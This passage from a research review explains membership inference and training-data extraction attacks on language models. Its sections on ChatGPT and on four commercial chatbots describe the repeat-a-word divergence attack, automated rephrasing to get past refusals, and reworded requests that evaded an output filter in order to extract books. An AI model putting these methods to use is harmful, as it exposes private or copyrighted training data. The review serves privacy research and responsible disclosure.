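| Members from 2019, non-members from 2024 | 90 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Both groups drawn at random from 2019 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The rule appears to be an excellent attack in the first row, but it uses no information about the model. An attack based on loss can succeed for the same reason. A model trained in 2020 will have a higher loss on letters about later drugs and vaccines, whether or not its training data included any of the hospital's letters.

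Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built methods of this kind, called blind baselines, for eight published test sets. They beat the best reported attack on all eight. Five of the results were:

| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
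| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all dates against one month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023. Checking dates alone found 52.3% of the members, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared found nearly all of them. For the scientific papers, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. LAION-MI shows how hard such a dataset is to repair afterwards. Its non-members were foreign captions translated into English and selected to resemble the members, but stray Russian letters still marked some of them as non-members.

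These results mean that the tests could not show whether the attacks had extracted anything from the models. Even the Pile's own split may not be perfectly clean. In *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), a blind word classifier had an AUC of 0.646 on a benchmark that Duan and colleagues had built from that split. They had removed some overlapping passages, which may have made the two groups slightly different. An attack should therefore have to beat a blind baseline as well as random guessing.

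### LiRA on thousands of language models

The near-chance results on the Pile could mean that language models leak little about membership, or that the low-compute scores are too weak to detect the leak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

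The training text came from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, the researchers trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of passages, so members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest pool held about 100 million passages. Most attacks used 128 reference models, 64 trained with a given passage and 64 without it.

In the realistic tests, each model trained on its text once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

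| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the models do leak membership, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since the last doubling by Hayes and colleagues improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Leakage showed no steady trend with model size, because larger models were trained on more text. When every model was trained on the same 8.3 million passages, larger ones leaked more.

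The attack did better under less typical conditions. It scored 0.620 on one small model after a single pass over the full training set, but 0.744 after two passes over half of it. It reached 0.797 on the 140-million-parameter model after ten passes. Many current models were probably trained under conditions less favourable to the attack than those in the realistic tests. OLMo 2 1B, which appears below, was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, and Duan and colleagues found that attacks generally weakened as a model trained on more text.

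### Verdicts that depend on luck

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether LiRA would classify a passage the same way if the developer retrained the model. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 passages, changing only the random seed that set the order of the text. The training set was much smaller than usual for a model of that size, which made the attack stronger than in the realistic tests. The attack's AUC averaged 0.752 and barely varied between copies.

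The verdicts on individual passages varied much more. At a false-positive rate of 2%, LiRA's verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because it flagged each of them in roughly half the copies. For 39.8% of members, including those, the verdicts from two randomly chosen copies would differ at least 40% of the time.

The order of the training text probably explains part of this. In a separate test, Hayes and colleagues found that passages used late in training were easier to detect than early ones, which the model had partly forgotten. The same letter might come near the end of training for one copy of the model and near the beginning for another.

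Hayes and colleagues argue that when a passage's verdict varies between training runs, a correct verdict is not reliable evidence that the passage was a member, because another run of the same training could have reversed it. That may be slightly too strong, since only about 0.03% of non-members had verdicts close to 50/50 across runs, and LiRA therefore still flagged unstable passages much more often when they were members. But which members it caught depended mostly on chance, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a particular letter was not in the training data.

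### What one reading leaves behind

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of a single document on a model trained with a real developer's recipe. The researchers repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had released enough detail for them to use the same text in the same order.

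The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, then tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert into the training data. The institute's released model was trained on the same text without these insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference model, closer than any a real attacker would have.

The main results covered 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once. Training on the document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with leaving it out. The probability rose more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but it also rose a lot for some documents the model had not trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack therefore identified only 3.8% of members, although its AUC was 0.767.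 If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be non-members.

| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (loss alone) | 0.519 |
| Nothing (Min-K%) | 0.527 |
| The released model from before this stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the same text in another order | 0.745 |
| The almost perfect reference | 0.767 |

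The scores that needed little compute missed most of the available signal, and even the best reference model left most individual documents undetected. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

Detection of the papers rose sharply with repetition. At a 1% false-positive rate, it was 6% for papers used once in training, 14% for those used twice, 41% for those used four times and 79% for those used eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. Still, a message copied across many web pages is probably much easier to detect than one that appears once.

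### Fine-tuned models

Membership inference is much easier when a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its letters. The dataset is small, training often goes through it several times, and an attacker can use the original model as a reference if it is public.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces EZ-MIA, an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. It uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model still fails to predict. Training on a passage changes little where the model already predicts the right token, but where the model is wrong, it raises the right token's probability, even if another token remains more likely. The attack adds up the increases in the right tokens' log-probabilities at these positions and divides them by the total of the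 decreases.

Suppose a letter has three such tokens, whose log-probabilities changed by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 during fine-tuning. Its score is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A letter with changes of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 scores 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so the first letter is more likely to be a member.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three passes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members, while the best earlier attack found 17.5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they found 14.0% and 1.8%, respectively. If one candidate in ten were a member, 88% of the candidates EZ-MIA flagged at the 1% rate would be members.

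The method of fine-tuning mattered more than the size of the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, whereas LoRA, a popular cheaper method, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. These are the shares of members that EZ-MIA found at a 1% false-positive rate in models fine-tuned on news articles:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
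| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA is therefore worth considering for private data, though the researchers tried only one configuration and the protection was weaker in larger models. Stopping training early is less effective. In a separate test with full fine-tuning, EZ-MIA found 54.1% of members after one pass through the training data.

The members and non-members came from the same datasets, so the comparison avoids the date problem in WikiMIA. Ilić and colleagues did not test pre-trained models, where they expect a much weaker signal.

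### Two newer attacks and their test data

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, introduced InfoRMIA, a version of RMIA that scores a record by its average margin over other records rather than by how many it beats. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of each dataset, so members and non-members were properly matched. After one pass over a set of news stories, InfoRMIA found 23.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 3.6% for LiRA. Both attacks used a single reference model, which puts LiRA at a disadvantage. For pre-trained models, InfoRMIA was among the strongest attacks on the benchmark that Duan and colleagues had built from the Pile.

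InfoRMIA can also score each token separately, which shows what the model has memorised in a passage. In a dataset of invented personal details, two of the ten passages with the highest scores contained no private information. In the news stories, by contrast, people's names had some of the highest scores. A membership score for a whole letter therefore gives little indication of whether the model has learned the patient's name or only the hospital's standard phrases.

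CAMIA, from *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), tracks how a model's uncertainty changes through a passage. Its AUCs for one model ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across six sets of text. The highest is far above anything LiRA achieved on random splits of web text, even after ten passes, so members and non-members may not have been closely matched in all six sets. Without a blind baseline for each set, these scores are weak evidence that CAMIA detects membership in pre-trained models.

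### Can membership inference prove what a model was trained on?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies need evidence that the companies used their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an ordinary membership attack can't provide it. A court would need to know the attack's false-positive rate, meaning how often it would wrongly indicate that a developer had used the work. Measuring that rate would require training the model repeatedly without the work. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the training runs.

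Testing the attack on other documents is no substitute. Documents written later differ in date and subject, as the blind baselines showed. Choosing documents from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date reduces that difference, but the developer may have collected the source years earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. A model may also predict a particular article well for reasons unrelated to membership, and testing the attack on a thousand other articles doesn't show how often that would happen with this one.

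Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged non-members as members when they closely resembled one. They described how a company accused in court could discredit an auditor by showing the judge these errors.

Another proposal compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a hypothetical in which J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because publication led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter in the rest of its training data.

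### Planted text and whole-dataset tests

Zhang and colleagues propose planting random text instead. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article, hidden from human readers, and later rank the model's loss on that number against its loss on the alternatives. If the developer never used the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it comes among the k lowest of N possible numbers by chance is therefore

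FPR ≤ k / N

With 1,000 possible numbers, treating a place in the lowest ten as a positive result gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The guarantee holds only if the newspaper chose the number at random and nobody copied it elsewhere. The method can't help with articles that are already public, and a developer might strip out hidden text before training. The model may also learn too little from one appearance to give a positive result.

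A publisher can instead watermark its text by favouring words chosen with a secret random key. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour the same words. The third option is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only when the tester combines weak evidence from multiple documents. The OLMo experiment supports this. With the almost perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the released model from before the final stage.

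The matching is essential, however many documents there are. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers made other papers more predictable too, even though the model had not trained on them. The log-probability of these other papers rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that came from inserting a particular paper. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated text could therefore mistake the effect of training on other journalism for proof of copying, and adding more articles would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

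A publisher could create proper pairs by preparing two similar articles at a time and tossing a coin to decide which to publish. It would have to do this before the developer collected the data, and other websites could still quote the published article.

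## Training text recovered from GPT-2, ChatGPT and later chatbots

Unlike membership inference, extraction attacks recover the training text itself. They have worked on GPT-2, ChatGPT and four commercial chatbots from 2025.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It released the model but not the text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). Although anyone could download GPT-2, the researchers used only its outputs and the probabilities it gave to tokens, as a customer of a paid endpoint might.

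The researchers generated three sets of 200,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long. They gave the model no text to continue for the first set, added randomness to the first 20 tokens of the second to vary the samples more, and supplied a few words of ordinary web text for the third. Most of the samples were likely to be new text, so the researchers needed a membership score to find the ones memorised from the training data.

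In the set that began with no text, only 9 of the 100 candidates chosen for low loss alone contained training text. Most of the false alarms were samples that repeated a phrase many times, which is easy for a language model to predict. Dividing the loss by the sample's compressed size corrects for this. Suppose one sample repeats "I love you" to the end, with a loss of 0.2 and a compressed size of 40 bytes. Another contains a web address full of random characters, with a loss of 0.5 and a compressed size of 200 bytes. The loss per byte is 0.005 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so the second is the better candidate. Random characters barely compress, and a model that predicts them well has probably memorised them. With this score, 59 of the 100 candidates contained training text, or 67 when the samples began with web text.

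The researchers tried six scores on each of the three sets and took 100 candidates from each combination, 1,800 in all. They searched for each candidate on Google, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data. OpenAI confirmed 604 different passages, about a third of the candidates.

Most of these passages were news stories, software licences, error logs or similar text. Excluding news stories, 46 passages named individual people. Thirty-two passages contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which had been online as contact details for a software project.

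GPT-2 also mixed memorised text with falsehoods. One output described a real murder from 2013 but attributed it to a victim of a nightclub shooting in 2016. Even when part of an output is confirmed to come from the training data, the rest may be false.

Some of the passages came from a single document, including the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation. This was surprising at the time because GPT-2 was hardly overfitted, with a loss only about 10% lower on training text than on new text. But one document can repeat the same text many times. Carlini and colleagues listed nine random strings that each appeared in only one document, but at least 10 times within it. Another page contained a long list of Reddit links. Of the links the researchers listed, GPT-2 could reproduce every one that appeared at least 33 times, but none that appeared 17 times or fewer. OpenAI had removed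 duplicate pages before training, but this did not remove repetition within a page. A long hospital file with Elena Marsh's name printed at the top of every page would repeat her name in the same way.

The true number of memorised passages is certainly higher than 604, since the researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. How much memorised text GPT-2 reproduces also depends heavily on the prompt. Given only the opening digits of pi, it continued correctly to 25 digits, but when the prompt also named the number, it reached 799.

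GPT-2 was free, so the attack mostly required computing time and work to check candidates. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which helped verify the results. OpenAI could not withdraw the copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded.

### ChatGPT

Checking outputs by hand is slow, and the developers of later models kept their training data secret. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset, which they assumed would overlap with ChatGPT's training data, and indexed it with a suffix array.

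A suffix array lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. To find out whether "nan" occurs in the word, a program finds where "nan" would fall in the list and checks whether the next entry begins with it. The next entry is "nana", so "nan" does occur. Because the list is in order, the program can find the place quickly even in terabytes of text.

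An output counted as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the index. To choose this threshold, the researchers compared the collections with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

The researchers queried ChatGPT through its paid endpoint, which returned text without token probabilities. OpenAI had tuned the model for conversation, so it replied to a passage instead of continuing it, and sometimes declined. When the researchers adapted the GPT-2 method to ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a match. The figure was 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the conversational tuning, so the tuning seemed to have protected the training data.

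The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After several hundred repetitions it often began producing other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the training data. With $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others contained poems, code and an exact bitcoin address. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* listed CNN, Goodreads, WordPress blogs and random internet comments among the sources.

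Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long repetition affects a model like the marker that separates documents in its training data. After that marker, a model starts a new text and ignores what came before, including, in this case, the conversation. They found some support for this in LLaMA, an open-weight model whose internal signals after many repetitions came to resemble those at the start of a document.

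Another test showed that the tuning had hidden the text without removing it. The researchers took the 1,000 longest training passages they had recovered from ChatGPT in the attack, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% exactly, while the related model without conversational tuning completed 75%. A developer who tested ChatGPT only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

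The researchers examined 15,000 outputs from the attack and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, or about 2,500. This rate doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions. The search also covered items such as web addresses and social media handles, and the researchers put the number of individuals affected in the dozens. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones, so an attacker would have had fairly good reason to believe them.

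When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 online, while the index had matched only 70. Both methods can confirm only text that is already public, so neither would have detected a private letter if ChatGPT had reproduced one from its training data.

An attacker with no index to check outputs against would have to use a membership score. With the compression score from the GPT-2 attack, slightly more than 30% of the best-ranked outputs could be found online, which Nasr and colleagues call high precision. The rest, about two in three, were unconfirmed. They also estimate that an attacker with a bigger budget might recover a gigabyte of text, assuming that ChatGPT's yield would grow with further queries as it did for a smaller open model.

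The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to reduce the problem. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tried, so blocking it in ChatGPT was worthwhile, but blocking one kind of request leaves the memorised text in the model's parameters. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later described two attacks that undo a model's tuning, and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

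### Whole books from four chatbots

The ChatGPT passages were mostly short, and the researchers could not choose which text they recovered. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract particular books. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through their paid endpoints in August and September 2025, again without access to token probabilities.

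The attacker gives the model the opening words of a book and asks it to continue. If the reply roughly matches the book, the attacker keeps asking for more without supplying any more of the text.

Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated method that sends randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

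To verify the results, a program compared the output with a copy of the book. It looked for runs of identical words in the same order, joined runs separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 matching words of a book of roughly 80,000, which is a recall of 4.0%. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

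| Model | Safeguards bypassed at the start | Recall | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading such figures as a ranking, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue it.

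The models also wrote a lot of text that resembled the books without copying them. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters in similar scenes, but its recall was zero. A matching passage had to be at least 100 words long to count as extraction, so such imitation was very unlikely to be counted.

The experiment with a famous novel shows that a commercial chatbot can store and reproduce very long texts. It is weak evidence of what would happen to a private letter that appeared in the training data once, because copies and quotations of the novel are all over the web.

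The researchers told the four developers about the method on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the disclosure. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though nothing indicates that the disclosure was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four developers have since released newer models, and these figures don't show how those models would respond.

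### How far the safeguards held

A company that runs a public endpoint can refuse requests, filter the answers and limit how many requests each customer sends. OpenAI could do none of this with GPT-2 because people could run the model on their own computers.

GPT-4.1's refusals were the most effective. Even after the researchers got past its first refusal, it stopped at the end of the first chapter. But an identical request sometimes succeeded after a delay. The researchers recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals, but this required more knowledge of the book because they had to supply the first sentence of every chapter. Claude's refusals were mostly ineffective after the first. Long replies could trigger another, but shorter ones avoided it, and the model then continued to the end of the book.

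Google also had an output filter. After several requests, Gemini's endpoint began to return empty replies with a link to an explanation about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers got round this by changing the settings and wording of their requests. A filter that recognises published books would not stop a model from reproducing a patient's letter unless the company also had a copy of the letter to compare with the output.

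Gemini produced three-quarters of a novel in 171 requests, and Grok produced slightly less in 52. An ordinary customer could easily make that many requests in a few days' work, so it would be hard to get customers to accept a rate limit low enough to prevent this. A rate limit would be more useful against the thousands of near-identical requests needed to get past GPT-4.1's first refusal, particularly if the company looked for altered copies of one request instead of just counting requests.

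Cost is also a weak barrier. Ahmed and colleagues accept that there are easier ways to pirate a Harry Potter book than paying $120 for a flawed copy, but a private document may have no cheaper source.

### Partly memorised text

A company can also withhold the model's token probabilities. Withholding them didn't protect the books, but it does hinder a newer attack on text that a model has only partly memorised.

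Extraction attacks usually use greedy decoding, which takes the model's most likely token at every step. One wrong token can change the rest of the text. Suppose a hospital letter in the training data reads "admitted with psittacosis", and after "admitted with" the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.40 and "psittacosis" 0.35. Greedy decoding chooses "pneumonia" and fails to recover the letter, even though 0.35 is a remarkably high probability for such a rare disease.

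Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use a smaller reference model to notice this. Their method, membership decoding, takes the 20 most likely tokens at each step and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = 2p / (1.5q + 0.5)

Here p is the token's probability in the target model and q is its probability in the reference model. If the reference model assigns 0.50 to "pneumonia" and 0.01 to "psittacosis", their scores are 0.64 and 1.36, so the attack selects "psittacosis" and continues to follow the letter's text.

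The constant 0.5 prevents very unlikely tokens from getting the highest score. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the target model and 0.0001 in the reference model has a ratio p/q of 100, while the ratio for "psittacosis" is 35. With the constant, the unlikely token's score is 0.04. In the tests, an attack that used the plain ratio recovered almost nothing.

Chen and Shokri tested the method on Pythia models, whose training data are public. They gave the model at least 100 tokens of a training passage and tried to recover the next ten. For each passage they also counted k, the number of those ten tokens that were not the model's first choice when it had the correct text up to that point. The results for the model with 6.9 billion parameters were:

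| Tokens that were not the first choice (k) | Share of passages | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by membership decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The method recovers some passages that greedy decoding can't, but it also gets wrong some that greedy decoding gets right. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that it would recover about 9.9% of the passages on its own, slightly less than the 10.5% from greedy decoding. An attacker would recover more by running both, but would then have to decide which output to believe.

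The paper describes the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorised. That label is too broad, because much of language is predictable anyway and k doesn't show whether training on a passage made its tokens easier to predict.

The attack needs the probabilities of several tokens at each step. In one test, when greedy decoding got a single token wrong, the correct token was among the 20 most probable about 80% of the time. An endpoint that reveals fewer tokens gives the attacker fewer chances to correct a mistake, and one that reveals only the top token stops the method. These restrictions would also take the probabilities away from customers who use them legitimately.

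### Telling real text from invented text

An attacker who generates several possible continuations of a passage has to choose among them. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership scores help with that choice. They used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data. For each passage, they supplied the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens and ranked them with 11 scores.

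The simplest score, the model's own probability for each continuation, ranked the correct one first for 50.8% of the passages. The best of the other scores did so for 51.0%. The benchmark's creators had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract, so neither figure applies to the training data as a whole.

Scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the top continuation. The best score compares the continuation's probability after its real opening with its probability without that opening. It had an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for the model's own probability. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, a blind baseline that used only the words reached 0.642, so the scores reflected something in the model as well as differences in the text.

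At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best score accepted 40.9% of the correct continuations and the model's own probability accepted 37.2%. Since about half of the top continuations were correct, roughly 89% of those accepted by the best score would be real, compared with 88% for the model's own probability, so the more elaborate score adds very little. With either one, the attacker gets a fairly reliable list but discards about three in five of the correct continuations.

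Al Sahili and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to extract the phone numbers in 2,000 of them. When they supplied the text leading up to a number that had appeared once in the fine-tuning data, Llama 3.2 completed it correctly in 33.5% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in 44.8%. For numbers repeated five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

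They used LoRA, the fine-tuning method that had greatly reduced membership leakage in tests by Ilić and colleagues. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on LoRA to keep a patient's phone number out of a model's answers. The Enron emails have long been public, though, so the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning, which would make the rates for a single appearance too high.

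## How much a language model memorises

How much of its training data a language model has memorised depends on how one measures memorisation. A model can assign a higher probability to a secret than to every alternative and still never output it, or it can reproduce a passage once in a thousand attempts. Only some measures count these cases as memorisation.

### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. The tester adds a sentence containing a random secret to the training data, trains the model, and ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it. Then

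exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so its maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, which it reaches when it ranks first. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 20 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the number, it will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

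In one test, the researchers added "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Of the billion candidate numbers, the model gave this one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The model was much smaller than its training text, so it could not have stored all of it. Greedy decoding would have missed the number, because the model's most probable first digit was 0.

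When the researchers tracked the secret's exposure during training, it peaked at about the point where the model's loss on new text was lowest, so overfitting did not explain the result. A developer who stopped training then, which is the ideal time to stop, would have released the model with the secret close to its most exposed.

Exposure also varied greatly between systems. A translation model completely memorised a secret that appeared four times. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, was trained on billions of word sequences. A secret inserted 10,000 times into that data reached an exposure of only 10, which ranked it in the top thousandth of candidates but too low for the researchers to extract it.

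Exposure is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models because a ranking can reveal slight traces of a secret that never appears in the model's answers. But testers calculate exposure on strings they invented, so it can't show what share of the real training data a model has memorised.

### Completing a passage from its opening

Researchers estimate the share of its training data that a model has memorised by giving it the openings of passages from that data and counting how many it continues exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They counted a passage as extractable if greedy decoding reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

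A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Passages that appeared more often in the training data were easier to extract. Longer prompts also increased the share completed, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 for the largest model. An attacker who knows only the first line of a hospital letter will therefore recover less than a tester who has nearly all of it.

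These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. In a fairer test on a random sample, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages when given all but the last 50 tokens. GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, completed 2%, mostly number sequences, stock phrases and other predictable text. The researchers estimated from such comparisons that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

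Those models are now several years old. Memorisation also rises with model size only within a model family. Even in 2022, a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile, completed a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

Developers have since used the prefix test in their own reports. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Google's PaLM and MADLAD-400 models memorised roughly 1% of the passages tested with about 50 tokens of context. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that the Gemma 3 models reproduce long passages much less often than the company's earlier models, and found no personal information in the memorised outputs.

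A low memorisation rate can still amount to a lot of text. A model that could reproduce only 0.01% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens could reproduce 1.5 billion tokens. Tests can also miss memorised text. Developers sample their training data evenly, so heavily repeated passages make up little of the test, and greedy decoding produces only one continuation for each passage.

### Many attempts at the same passage

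Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated the chance that a passage appears at least once in n attempts. If its chance on each attempt is q, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

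Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of completing Elena Marsh's discharge letter correctly on each attempt. The chance that an attacker has not seen the letter after n attempts is 0.999ⁿ, so the attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of seeing it and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. The model can predict each token well and still have only a 0.1% chance of completing the whole letter. For a continuation of 50 tokens, it gives each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average. A tester can measure the chance of a correct completion with a single query, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, instead of generating hundreds of answers.

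Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in their training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter model completed 1.3% of the emails with greedy decoding and 9.0% with unlimited random attempts. The 12-billion-parameter model completed 3.1% and 16.1%, respectively.

The greedy rate can, however, overstate how much an attacker could extract in only a few attempts. On the smaller model, an attacker who wanted a 50% chance of extracting each email needed more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate. Limiting repeated queries therefore helps somewhat, although many attackers can check a phone or card number elsewhere and need to see it only once.

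With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To test this, Hayes and colleagues used emails from another collection, which they treated as unseen in training. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced by the 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The model had therefore probably memorised most of the Enron emails it reproduced. The comparison is loose because the other emails came from a set compiled for spam filtering, which may itself have made them harder to predict.

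### Comparison with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every claim of memorisation needs such a comparison, with the unseen text matched as closely as possible. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect passages from the training data and similar passages that the model cannot have seen.
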